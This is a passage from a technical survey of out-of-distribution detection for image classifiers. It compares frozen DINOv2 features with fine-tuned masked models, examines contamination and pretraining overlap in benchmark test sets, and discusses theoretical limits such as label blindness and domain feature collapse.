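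Class-wise Mahalanobis distance would catch the unfamiliar class in this example. It divides the squared difference of 4 by the within-class variance of 0.04, so the informative feature contributes 100. The other features together contribute about 100, with a standard deviation of only 14. Labels can therefore improve a detector even when the encoder stays frozen.

### Frozen features for industrial defects

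Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All*, use frozen DINOv2 features to find defects in manufactured items. Their method, Dinomaly2, trains a second network to reconstruct the features of flawless images:

1. Pass the image through the frozen encoder and take the patch features from eight middle layers.
2. Add up the features from these layers and pass them through a small network that randomly drops some of its activations during training.
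3. Use a decoder to reconstruct two groups of the original features, one from the shallower layers and one from the deeper layers.
4. Compare the original features g with the reconstruction ĝ at each patch, average the errors of the two groups, and take the mean of the largest 1% of errors in the resulting map as the image's score.

The error for patch n is one minus the cosine similarity:

$$A(n) = 1 - \frac{g(n) \cdot \hat g(n)}{\lVert g(n) \rVert \, \lVert \hat g(n) \rVert}$$

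Scoring an image by its largest 1% of errors keeps a small scratch from being lost in the average, without making the score depend on a single point. The random dropping and the loose grouping of layers are meant to stop the decoder from over-generalising and reconstructing defects too well, which is also a problem in pixel reconstruction.

On MVTec, a single ViT-Base version covering all 15 products reached an AUROC of 99.8%. With only four flawless images per product, it reached 98.1%, compared with 74.9% for PatchCore under the same conditions. Results were lower outside factories, at 86.7% on medical scans and 84.8% on drone footage.

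Without the five additions that Guo and colleagues propose, their method reached 98.7% on MVTec and 96.2% on VisA, another set of product images. In the same shortened training runs, including all five raised these scores to 99.7% and 98.9%. Most of the performance therefore came from frozen features and ordinary feature reconstruction. Guo and colleagues also report that detection improves with larger encoders, higher image resolution and better pretraining.

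These results do not show that the same encoder is best for recognising new classes. Dinomaly2 uses patch features from the middle of the network to find local faults, whereas Barkley and colleagues use one final vector for the whole image.

### The conflicting results for DINOv2

In MOODv2, Li and colleagues report much weaker results for DINOv2. With ImageNet as the ID data, its AUROC averaged only 61.59% over eight scores. Their DINOv2 had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, and they did not test nearest neighbours, so either difference might explain the gap.

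The two studies share three confidence-based scores and two sources of OOD images, which makes a closer comparison possible. The table gives AUROC.

| Score and OOD dataset | DINOv2 in MOODv2 | Fine-tuned, Zhao and colleagues | Frozen, Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, iNaturalist | 62.13% | 94.76% | 98.15% |
| Softmax confidence, Textures | 47.49% | 85.81% | 85.82% |
| Maximum logit, iNaturalist | 69.98% | 94.59% | 98.22% |
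| Maximum logit, Textures | 54.70% | 84.16% | 85.25% |
| Energy, iNaturalist | 80.34% | 93.19% | 96.86% |
| Energy, Textures | 73.89% | 81.92% | 82.36% |

Fine-tuning lowered the results by at most four points in these comparisons, while the results in MOODv2 are 8 to 38 points below those of the other fine-tuned network. Neither the choice of score nor fine-tuning in general can explain this gap. The test images may differ slightly, since Li and colleagues removed four overlapping categories from Textures, but that should have made their test easier.

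The most likely explanation is a fault in the particular network. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Li and colleagues, the same DINOv2 encoder separated CIFAR-10 from larger photographs with a Mahalanobis AUROC of 99.99%. But when one CIFAR-10 class was ID and the others were OOD, its residual score averaged only 66.9%, compared with 94.6% for the label-pretrained ViT. Its features apparently reflected the blur of enlarged images but held little usable information about what the images showed. In contrast, the DINOv2 encoder tested by Barkley and colleagues separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 95.2%, even after they had made the resolutions equal.

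Fine-tuning may have caused this by damaging the pretrained features. Zhao and colleagues first trained only the new classifier for three epochs to keep training stable, which suggests that they saw this as a risk. The weights could also have loaded incorrectly. Li and colleagues say all their encoders use 16-pixel patches, whereas Zhao and colleagues used a DINOv2 with 14-pixel patches. A 14-pixel colour patch contains 588 numbers and a 16-pixel patch contains 768, so the first-layer weights of one network do not fit the other. If the software skipped that layer when loading the weights, the layer would have kept its random starting values.

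These faults are guesses, but measuring the network's ImageNet classification accuracy would be a simple way to check for them. Until someone does, MOODv2's results are poor evidence against DINOv2 and can't support the claim that masked pretraining is better than DINOv2's training for detecting OOD images.

### Choosing between frozen DINO features and a fine-tuned masked model

A fine-tuned masked model still does better on several tests. The next table compares detectors on the two OOD datasets used in both MOODv2 and Zhao et al., with ImageNet-1K as the ID data.

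| Detector | iNaturalist AUROC | iNaturalist FPR95 | Textures AUROC | Textures FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 98.26% | 3.01% | 91.05% | 35.30% |
| DINOv2 fine-tuned with experts | 98.82% | 2.74% | 95.38% | 18.58% |
| Fine-tuned BEiT, ViM | 99.59% | 1.83% | 94.25% | 24.69% |

BEiT beat frozen DINOv2 on both datasets, though the difference in Textures images may have helped it. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, MOOD also beat a frozen DINOv3, by 99.4% to 97.0%, both with ViT-Large. With the datasets reversed, MOOD reached 98.3% and ReSCOPED on DINOv3 reached 94.3%.

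This advantage may come more from labels than from masking. Both masked models learned from ID labels, and DINOv2 overtook BEiT on Textures once it also had suitable training with labels. No study here fine-tunes a masked encoder and DINOv2 with the same recipe, so the evidence doesn't establish that BEiT is the better starting point for a developer who has labels.

Fine-tuning makes the most sense when the system needs an accurate classifier anyway and the unfamiliar images are likely to resemble the known classes. The classifier and detector can then share one encoder, so detection adds little computation. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, fine-tuning also made the DINOv2 classifier about four points more accurate.

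Frozen DINO features suit a developer who has few labels, several ID datasets or a set of known classes that changes often. Adding a class to a nearest-neighbour detector only requires encoding its images, storing their features and resetting the threshold. However, if the system's classifier uses another network, each test image needs a second encoder pass. The easiest approach is to build the frozen detector first, test it on realistic near-OOD images, and fine-tune only if it misses too many of them.

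## Choosing test images that give a fair measure

Most of the results so far come from a few popular test sets, which can be misleading. The encoder may have learned the "unfamiliar" classes in pretraining, or the OOD images may contain objects from ID classes. A detector may also separate ID and OOD images by an incidental property, such as sharpness.

### Classes seen in pretraining

In *MOODv2*, Li and colleagues write that OOD detection becomes more or less trivial if the network has seen similar images in training. They acknowledge that ImageNet-21k, the dataset used to train MOOD's encoder, probably overlaps with the CIFAR and Places test sets. For MOODv2 they test on Textures, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O instead, and claim that this rules out overlap.

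*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) explains that the 2,000 images in ImageNet-O come from ImageNet-21k, excluding the classes in ImageNet-1K. An encoder pretrained on all of ImageNet-21k has therefore probably trained on these test images, and one pretrained with labels has also learned their classes.

The other sets probably share classes with ImageNet-21k too. OpenImage-O consists of varied photographs from Flickr, and few everyday objects are missing from ImageNet-21k's 21,843 classes. Comparing class names is not enough to find the overlap. For example, the Species dataset contains only species that its creators thought were absent from ImageNet-21k. Bitterwolf and colleagues took 35 of the 64 classes in their test set, NINCO, from Species. When they checked all 64 with the help of an ImageNet-21k classifier, only 9 had no overlap, so at least 26 of the 35 Species classes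 must overlap with ImageNet-21k.

It is less clear how much a detector benefits from overlap. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested six architectures with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. The table, calculated from their results, shows how many points pretraining took off the average FPR95.

| Score | 55 NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21k | 9 classes that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 14.2 | 7.5 |
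| Mahalanobis distance | 10.4 | 17.7 |

Pretraining helped more on the overlapping classes for all six architectures with softmax confidence, but more on the other classes for five of the six with Mahalanobis distance. Bitterwolf and colleagues see no substantial difference overall, and they warn that the two groups differ in size and difficulty. Overlap can't explain the whole benefit, since pretraining also helped on classes that don't overlap. But these networks learned from ImageNet-21k's labels, so the results may not apply to masked pretraining.

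A detector can also miss a class that the encoder has learned to recognise well. A ViT classifier trained on ImageNet-21k, which has a fur seal class, correctly classified 92% of NINCO's Galápagos fur seals. A ViT fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K often classified them as sea lions, which are an ID class, and a detector using Mahalanobis distance on its features accepted 98% of them as ID.

*Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) studies, as a separate task, whether a pretrained network can detect what it calls PT-OOD images, which resemble the pretraining data but lie outside the ID classes. The task is realistic because a system built on a general encoder will often encounter objects that were in the encoder's pretraining data but not in the classifier's training data. Results on this task do not show how the system would handle objects absent from both.

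Some encoders, such as CLIP and DINOv2, are trained on web-scale image collections. A tester with access to the collection can check for overlap by searching it for near-copies of the test images and for other images of the same classes. Without access, the safest assumption is that the collection includes most common objects, animals and scenes. Photographs taken after the collection was complete cannot be in it, but similar ones may be.

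Zhang and colleagues normally require classifiers in OpenOOD v1.5 to be trained on the ID images, but make an exception for these two encoders. In their tests, a linear classifier on DINOv2 features detected both near-OOD and far-OOD images better than a ViT of the same size trained on ImageNet-1K. That comparison cannot separate the benefit of self-supervised training from that of training on a far wider range of images.

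### ID images in OOD test sets

An image's label describes only its main subject. If a dataset's creators choose OOD images by label alone, they can let in ID objects in two ways. The first, which Bitterwolf and colleagues call categorical contamination, occurs when the OOD class is itself an ID class or part of one. For example, Places has a class for hayfields and ImageNet-1K has one for hay. In incidental contamination, the label is acceptable but the photograph also shows an ID object, such as a plate beside a table knife, or a zebra in the "striped" texture class.

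Wang and colleagues had already criticised this practice in the ViM study. They found that many images in the Places and SUN test sets were indistinguishable from in-distribution images, and that the "bubbly" category in Textures overlapped with ImageNet's bubble class. They removed four overlapping categories from Textures.

Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet-1K. The table gives the share that contained an ID object, leaving out unclear cases. SSB, the Semantic Shift Benchmark, draws its easy and hard OOD classes from ImageNet-21k.

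| Test set | Images containing an ID object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| Textures without the four categories | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Contamination sets a floor under the measured error. If a share c of the test images are really ID, the detector accepts a fraction a of those, and its true FPR95 is F, the measured value is

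$$F_{\text{measured}} = c\,a + (1 - c)\,F$$

A detector that rejected every true OOD image in Places but accepted the contaminated images as often as ordinary ID ones (a = 0.95) would have a measured FPR95 of 56.5%. Real detectors often accept fewer of the contaminated images, because the ID object may be small or partly hidden.

ID objects in an OOD test set can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose 40% of the test images are contaminated in this way. A strong detector accepts 10% of the true OOD images and 90% of the contaminated ones, so its measured FPR95 is 42%. A weak detector accepts 25% of the true OOD images but only 50% of the contaminated ones, so its measured FPR95 is 35%. The weak detector appears better because it fails to recognise half of the ID objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues give a real example, a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. A ViT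 confidently recognised the oranges, which are an ID class, and this counted as an error. A ResNet-50 wrongly predicted "squirrel monkey", but its confidence was so low that it rejected the image, and this counted as correct.

Contamination considerably affects published comparisons. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Places sample, a ViT's FPR95 fell by 19.6 points with softmax confidence and by 26.3 with Mahalanobis distance. On Species, it fell by 25.6 and 33.2 points respectively. Contamination had therefore reduced the feature-based score's measured advantage by about seven points.

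Contaminated test images, meaning those that contain ID objects, may account for some of the errors reported earlier. Frozen DINOv2 accepted about 43% of the Places images as ID, but nearly 60% of the images in the commonly used Places set contain ID objects, so in principle every image it accepted could be contaminated. MOODv2's FPR95 of 40.80% on ImageNet-O may also be too high, by about 15 points if the detector accepted nearly all of the contaminated images.

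### Checking image by image

Wang and colleagues built OpenImage-O to avoid choosing images by label. They started from the 125,436 test images of OpenImages, which came from Flickr without a predefined list of classes. Labellers saw each image alongside the ten ID classes that an ImageNet classifier ranked most likely, with the most similar ImageNet photograph from each class. They judged whether the image belonged to any of the ten, or marked it "difficult". At least two people labelled each image independently. Wang and colleagues kept only the 17,632 images that their labellers agreed were OOD, and spot-checked the results.

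The list of ten is the weak point, because a labeller may overlook an ID object that the classifier also missed. This could account for some of the 4.9% contamination that the later audit found. Even so, only the iNaturalist plants were less contaminated.

NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") is smaller and stricter. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected all of its 5,879 images themselves, and rejected candidates that were ambiguous or showed even part of an ID object. They also read the ID classes broadly. ImageNet's orangutan class includes the scientific name of the Bornean species, but also the plain name "orangutan", so they excluded Sumatran orangutans too. Northern elephant seals count as OOD because they lack the external ears of sea lions, which are an ID class.

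NINCO's classes were chosen deliberately, since nobody can draw a random sample from everything a system might encounter. More than half of them come from collections of wild species, so a detector's average on NINCO depends heavily on how it handles plants, animals and fungi. A developer of a warehouse system would learn more from the detector's results on individual classes that resemble the system's surroundings.

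### Narrow sets and sets chosen to fool a classifier

A detector may do well on a test set with one theme because it responds to that theme. Textures contains images of surfaces and patterns, often without a whole object, so a score that is sensitive to unusual texture can do very well on it and still miss unfamiliar objects. With BiT, for example, the feature residual was excellent on Textures but weak on iNaturalist.

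Wang and colleagues call this weakness "hackability". They measured it as the gap between the best and the average AUROC of nine scores on BiT. The gap was 5.6 points on OpenImage-O, 6.1 on iNaturalist, 10.5 on Textures and 14.4 on ImageNet-O. They argue that a method can more easily improve its result on a set with a large gap. The measure is rough, because a gap also appears when one score is simply better than the rest. ImageNet-O, which has the largest gap, has no single theme but is unusual in another way.

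ImageNet-O contains only images to which a ResNet-50, trained on 200 of the ImageNet classes, gave high confidence. This makes the set hard, but not equally hard for every detector. Suppose two detectors each wrongly accept 20% of OOD images as in-distribution, and their errors are independent. If a test set keeps only the OOD images that the first detector accepts, the first detector's error rate on it will be 100% and the second's will still be 20%, although the two are equally good.

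ImageNet-O therefore puts softmax confidence at a disadvantage, especially on networks that resemble the ResNet-50. On BiT, a close relative of the ResNet-50, softmax confidence accepted 97% of ImageNet-O images as in-distribution, while ViM accepted 62%. Some of that difference must come from how the images were selected. Zhang and colleagues criticise another benchmark for including ImageNet-O and leave the dataset out of their own. When comparing feature-based and confidence-based scores, it is best to report ImageNet-O results separately or leave them out.

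Resolution and compression cause similar problems. Zhang and colleagues exclude the resized versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN because both contain obvious artefacts. One remedy is to take ID and OOD images from the same source, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are both subsets of Tiny Images. Splitting one dataset's classes into ID and OOD goes further but has its own difficulties. For ImageNet, the shared source would be ImageNet-21k, but sets drawn from it are prone to both contamination and pretraining overlap. No available set avoids every problem, so it makes sense to use several.

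OpenOOD v1.5 includes a harder test that checks whether detectors rely on incidental cues by requiring them to accept altered ID images as well. It adds to the ID data corrupted photographs, images in other styles such as drawings, and a newly collected set of ordinary ImageNet images. The near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K fell by more than 10% for most methods, so much of what their scores detect is evidently a change in appearance.

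### OpenOOD and current practice

OpenOOD v1.5 is still a sensible starting point for ImageNet-1K. Its near-OOD sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and its far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. It sets aside 5,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, plus separate OOD images, for choosing settings, and keeps the other 45,000 for testing. In earlier studies, researchers often tuned their detectors on the OOD test images, which made the results too optimistic.

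The audit found 41.6% contamination in the benchmark's SSB-hard set. Zhang and colleagues use 980 of its 1,000 classes, but dropping 20 classes is unlikely to have removed most of the contamination. An average over SSB-hard and NINCO therefore mixes a contaminated set with a clean one. The benchmark also takes its OOD images for choosing settings from OpenImage-O, one of the test sets. These images differ from the test images, but they may still favour settings that suit OpenImage-O.

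Zhang and colleagues planned a second version that would extend the benchmark to object detection, segmentation and text. Meanwhile, more hand-checked sets have come into use. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, a manually curated set of 31,807 images from 637 classes. It also describes ImageNet-O, an older set, as a valuable benchmark.

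### A testing procedure

A developer comparing a masked encoder with other detectors could proceed as follows:

1. List all the data that each encoder has trained on, including any labels. Mark the OOD classes that appear there and report them separately from the rest. If the data are not public, say that the overlap is unknown.
2. Inspect the OOD images. A random sample of 400 estimates a contamination rate near 50% to within about 5 points, and one near 5% to within about 2. If the rate is high, clean the set or replace it. Bitterwolf and colleagues have released 2,715 cleaned images from eleven existing sets.
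3. Include at least two near-OOD sets as well as far-OOD ones. Try to separate each set from the ID images using only file size, sharpness or average colour. If this works well, equalise the images or drop the set.
4. Add simple synthetic inputs, such as blank images, which a faulty camera might produce. Bitterwolf and colleagues count a test as failed if the FPR95 is above 10%. On one pretrained ViT, ViM accepted every plain white image and 46% of the grey ones.
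5. Give every encoder the same architecture, image size, labelled data and fine-tuning recipe, and run the same scores on each. Include softmax confidence and energy. Repeat the training where possible, since a single run cannot show whether a one-point lead is due to chance.
6. Set the threshold using held-out ID images, and fix any adjustable settings without OOD images if none will be available in practice. Use a different group of ID images for the final test, because settings fitted to the test images make the results look better than they are.
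7. Report AUROC and FPR95 for every test set, and for every class where the set has classes. An average FPR95 of 20% could mean that the detector misses a fifth of every class, or that it misses one class in five completely.

Even good detectors can do badly on some classes. In tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, the best combination, a pretrained ViT with Mahalanobis distance, had an average FPR95 of 27.5% over NINCO's classes. But it accepted 84% of the doughnuts, which the network confused with bagels, and 73% of the chicken quesadillas, which it confused with burritos.

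## When self-supervised features miss what makes an input unfamiliar

A detector can accept an unfamiliar image because its features do not capture the property that makes the image unfamiliar. Encoders trained without labels are particularly at risk, since the training task alone determines which properties they keep. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, call this failure "label blindness" and prove that it must happen under certain conditions. Scores from masked models can fail in much the same way, even though these models do not fully meet those conditions.

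### The label-blindness argument

Suppose that a photograph of a face has two independent parts, the person's identity $x_1$ and their expression $x_2$, and that an encoder learns to tell people apart. This task, $y_1$, needs only the identity. Yang, Yu and Desell assume that training chooses the features z to minimise

$$L = I(x_1, x_2; z) - \beta\, I(z; y_1)$$

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The first term measures how much information the features keep about the whole image, and the second measures how much they keep that is relevant to the task. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms.

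The theorem covers features that keep everything the task needs and also minimise L. For such features,

$$I(x_2; z) = 0$$

The second term of the loss is the same for all features that are sufficient for the task, so the loss is lowest for those that keep the least information overall. With 16 equally likely people and eight equally likely expressions, identity takes 4 bits and expression takes 3. Features that encode only identity do the task as well as features that encode both, but they keep 4 bits instead of 7, so full compression removes the expression.

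A corollary shows that choosing the training images by expression does not help the encoder learn expression. If the ID set contains only happy and neutral faces, it still has the same mix of people, because expression and identity are independent. The task is therefore unchanged, and the encoder again learns nothing about expression. Angry faces then have the same feature distribution as happy ones, so any score computed from the features has an AUROC of 50%.

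Yang, Yu and Desell conclude that no detector trained without labels can work for every possible set of classes. Any encoder that compresses images discards some information, and someone could define classes by that information. This does not show how often encoders discard properties that people care about.

### When the features hold a little information

The two parts of a real image are rarely independent, so Yang, Yu and Desell use Fano's inequality for partial dependence. If $P_e$ is the chance of error when guessing which of K classes an image belongs to, then

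$$H_b(P_e) + P_e \log_2(K-1) \ge H(y) - I(z; y)$$

where H(y) is the entropy of the classes and $H_b(P_e)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $P_e$.

Eight equally likely expressions have an entropy of 3 bits. If the features share no information with them, the right side is 3, and the left side reaches 3 only when $P_e$ is 7/8, the error rate of a random guess. If they share one bit, the right side falls to 2 and $P_e$ must be at least about 0.37. If they share two bits, $P_e$ must be at least about 0.14.

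The actual error can be much higher than these lower bounds. If the one bit only separates the expressions into two groups of four, the best guess is still wrong three times in four.

Fano's inequality also concerns naming the class, which is a different task from detecting a new one. Suppose four of the expressions are ID and four are OOD. If the single bit separates the ID expressions from the OOD ones, it is enough for perfect detection, despite the naming error of 3/4. If each of the bit's two groups contains two ID and two OOD expressions, the bit is useless for detection. Low mutual information therefore makes poor detection likely but does not determine the AUROC.

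### Adjacent OOD detection

Ordinary benchmarks can hide label blindness because their ID and OOD images come from different datasets and differ in many ways. In the Adjacent OOD test, Yang, Yu and Desell draw both from one dataset. They pick a quarter of its classes at random as OOD, train on the rest, and repeat this with three different splits.

The experiments used about 36,000 faces with seven expressions, the Stanford Cars dataset with 196 models of car, and Food-101 with 101 dishes, all reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The supervised baseline was a ResNet-50 with softmax confidence as its OOD score. The methods without labels included SimCLR (a contrastive method), a network trained to predict rotations, and the diffusion inpainting method of Zhenzhen Liu and colleagues. CLIPN, a version of CLIP adapted for OOD detection, used the class names but was not trained on the in-distribution images.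 The table gives AUROC.

| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, softmax confidence | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance | 55.0% | 52.7% | 64.4% |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 52.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Rotation prediction, nearest neighbours | 46.1% | 51.1% | 49.7% |
| Diffusion inpainting, LPIPS error | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| CLIPN, best score on cars and food | 44.2% | 81.1% | 84.9% |

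Without labels or class names, every method performed close to chance on faces and cars. Yet SimCLR with nearest neighbours had an AUROC of at least 98% on all three datasets when the OOD images came from CIFAR. This difference fits the theory, because features that ignore facial expression can still separate a face from a truck.

Labels helped, but the supervised detector was also poor. With its threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, it also accepted 88% of the unfamiliar expressions, 89% of the cars and 81% of the food. Training without labels was less of a disadvantage on CIFAR-10, where SimCLR reached 77.6% and the supervised network 85.3%. Yang, Yu and Desell suggest that CIFAR-10's classes look less alike and that SimCLR learns more relevant features from them.

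CLIPN's results depended on its pretraining captions, which is another case of pretraining overlap. The captions often named car models and dishes, but images captioned "angry" often contained no face. One, for example, showed an angry fist.

Yang, Yu and Desell also prove that a random training sample always leaves some chance of meeting a new class, though that chance may be tiny. With eight equally likely classes, the probability that a new image belongs to a class missing from n random training images is $(7/8)^n$, which is 26% for ten images and less than two in a million for 100. More practically, they point out that real datasets are not random samples over time. A collection of scans made today cannot include a disease that appears next year, and scans of that disease may closely resemble the existing ones.

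### How far this applies to masked models

Diffusion inpainting is the only masked reconstruction method in these experiments, which include neither MAE nor BEiT. Its AUROC was between 51.6% and 55.3% on the three datasets, with either LPIPS or squared pixel error. These results are relevant to reconstruction scores but are weak evidence about masked encoders. The squares that the checkerboard mask leaves visible may show enough of the mouth and eyebrows for the model to complete a new expression as well as a familiar one. The model would then be over-generalising, which it could do even if it had information about expressions.

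MAE does not meet the theorem's main condition, because its task requires both parts of the image. Its random masks sometimes cover the mouth, and the network then has to predict pixels that depend on the expression. MAE's loss also has no explicit penalty for keeping extra information, whereas the theorem assumes full compression.

BEiT may be more likely to miss what makes an input unfamiliar, because it is trained to predict codes instead of pixels. Each code is one of 8,192, so it holds at most 13 bits, and it replaces 768 pixel values. If two expressions produce the same codes, predicting those codes does not train the encoder to distinguish them. This is an inference from BEiT's design, and the encoder may still keep details that the codes omit.

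Information can also be present in the features but barely affect a distance score. Suppose ID features have 768 independent directions, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their squared Mahalanobis distance averages 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. If an unfamiliar expression shifts one direction by three standard deviations without changing the others, the average rises by only 9, and the AUROC is about 56%. A classifier trained to use that one direction would reach 98%.

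An AUROC near 50% cannot show whether the encoder lost the relevant information or the distance score failed to use it. A better test is to train a classifier on the frozen features with labels for the property in question. If the classifier succeeds where the distance score fails, the encoder kept the information and the score did not use it.

Changing the score while keeping the same features gives similar evidence. Janiak and colleagues found that relative Mahalanobis distance greatly improved detection with EVA-02, a transformer whose pretraining includes predicting features of hidden patches. In some cases, encoders pretrained on ImageNet-21k matched or beat versions fine-tuned on ImageNet. Much of the useful information must already have been in the features. However, relative Mahalanobis distance uses ID class labels, so this does not show that a detector could find that information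 without them.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured the two causes of failure separately. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on both ID and OOD features from four ImageNet networks. The errors it still made suggested that the features overlapped. They also used OOD images to choose the most useful directions for Mahalanobis distance, which raised AUROC by more than ten points on average and closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle for the two vision transformers.

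Developers could not choose which directions to use in advance, because the choice depended on the OOD data. The 32 directions that best revealed the classes in ImageNet-OOD, a hand-checked test set, made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist.

Scale reduced both problems slowly. Even with the largest DINOv2 encoder, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points below perfect. Li, Lu and colleagues call this error irreducible for any score. That claim is too strong because their oracle uses only a linear boundary, and a nonlinear score might separate features that the oracle could not.

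### The opposite failure of labelled training

The theorem holds for any training task, with or without labels, and *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) applies it to classification. If every training image is a satellite photograph, knowing that an image is a satellite photograph does not help to classify it. A fully compressed classifier would discard that information, and could then accept a handwritten digit as a type of land use.

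The experiments used datasets that each contain one kind of image, such as leaf diseases, tissue samples or playing cards. A third of the classes in each dataset served as adjacent OOD data, with five different splits. Other OOD images came from unrelated datasets. The table gives averages over ten datasets for a small DINOv2 encoder, either frozen or fine-tuned on the ID labels.

| Detector | AUROC, held-out classes | FPR95, held-out classes | AUROC, other datasets | FPR95, other datasets |
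|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, nearest neighbours | 65.1% | 79.7% | 99.6% | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuned, softmax confidence | 75.1% | 65.4% | 82.0% | 43.0% |
| Fine-tuned, Mahalanobis distance | 75.9% | 62.5% | 93.4% | 18.5% |
| Frozen filter, then fine-tuned Mahalanobis | 76.1% | 62.1% | 99.0% | 2.9% |

The frozen encoder almost always recognised a different kind of image but often missed a new class of the same kind. Fine-tuning made it better at detecting new classes but worse at detecting different kinds of image. Both encoders started from the same weights, though their scores in the table were computed differently. Using nearest neighbours on the fine-tuned features as well gave AUROCs of 75.8% and 91.0%, so the trade-off does not depend on the choice of score.

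The detector in the last row has two stages. The frozen encoder first rejects images whose features are too far from those of the training images, and the fine-tuned encoder scores the rest. This keeps most of the advantages of both, but the combined detector still accepted 62% of images from the held-out classes.

The first stage is sensitive to unusual training images because Yang, Kar and colleagues set its threshold to accept 99% of all training images. Their eleventh dataset, of rocks, included a photograph of a marble countertop. The detector accepted 52.5% of images from other datasets when its second stage used a fine-tuned ResNet-50 and nearest neighbours. Changing the first stage's threshold to accept 98% of training images cut this to 27.9%.

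These results do not measure mutual information directly. Good detection shows that the features hold the relevant information. When detection is poor, the features may still hold it, since Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge that a detector may use the information badly.

### Are the scores answering the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues object more broadly that neither feature-based nor confidence-based scores measure whether an image came from a different distribution. A feature-based score measures whether the image's features are unusual for the training set, and a confidence-based score measures how uncertain the classifier's prediction is among the known classes.

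A photograph with several ImageNet objects in it is ID, but the classifier may be unsure which one to name. When Li, Lu and colleagues used only such photographs as ID data, confidence-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. An OOD image can also have features like those of an ID class. The same researchers trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats', and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%.

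Another of their examples is weaker. Confidence-based scores did no better than chance on the "striped" class of the Textures dataset, but that class includes images of zebras. Zebras are an ImageNet class, so accepting those images as in-distribution is not necessarily an error.

Learning the ID distribution perfectly would not answer the question either. If π is the proportion of OOD images, the odds that an image x is OOD are

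$$\frac{p(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{p(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})}$$

A model of the ID data can estimate how likely an image is among the ID data, but not how likely it is among the OOD data. The original argument for MOOD is that masked training helps because it teaches the network the real ID distribution, but even a network that learned this distribution would have the same limitation.

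Li, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers. ID values have a mean of 0, OOD values have a mean of 2, and both have a variance of 1. The true ID density scores values far from 0 on either side as unusual, and its AUROC is about 86%. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below 0, scores larger values as more unusual, and its AUROC is 92%, the best possible for this pair of distributions.

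But if the OOD values in the same example had a mean of −2 instead, the wrong model would fall to 8%, while the true density would stay at 86%. A score based only on ID data is rarely the best for a particular kind of OOD image, but it can be a reasonable choice when nobody knows which kind will appear. The objection means that these scores aren't guaranteed to work, but they can still be useful, as the far-OOD results with frozen DINOv2 show.

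The direct alternative is to train a classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li, Lu and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the ID classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network recognised bottles and cans as OOD because they resemble cups, but it failed to recognise hamsters and mice as OOD. They conclude that this approach works only when the OOD examples represent the OOD inputs the system will encounter.

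A later paper, *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), reports a similar gap on other benchmarks between an oracle and scores that use no OOD data, but finds that some failures have a simpler cause. One benchmark had counted a training class as OOD, and correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. Poor results on a near-OOD test are therefore evidence of a fundamental limit only once someone has checked the test for errors.

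Some of the newest encoders still have this difficulty. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set, which removes many incidental differences between datasets. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, every supervised configuration also accepted most of the OOD images, across eight encoders that included the seven-billion-parameter DINOv3. In separate tests of networks that match images with text, only one score also compared individual patches, and it performed best on four of the eight networks. A single vector for the whole image may therefore omit local evidence that the patch features retain.

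### Familiar classes that look different

Distance scores can also make the reverse error, rejecting a familiar class because its images look different. Suppose new lighting shifts 20 of the 768 directions in the earlier example by three standard deviations each. The average squared distance rises from 768 to 948. A threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary ID images would then reject about 99% of familiar expressions in the new light, but only about 8% of the unfamiliar expressions in the old light.

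Di Salvo and colleagues tested microscope images of dividing and non-dividing cells, and counted images from new scanners as OOD even though they show the same two classes. By that definition, MaRS succeeds with an AUROC of 93.4% and softmax confidence fails with 46.7%. But a hospital that wants its classifier to keep working after it buys a new scanner might prefer softmax confidence. If the scores for images from familiar and new scanners had bell-shaped distributions of equal width, MaRS would reject about two-thirds of the images from new scanners at the usual threshold, and softmax confidence would reject about 4%.

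Accepting those images makes sense only if the classifier is still accurate on them. A low rejection rate does not show this, so the hospital would need to test the classifier on some labelled images from the new scanner.

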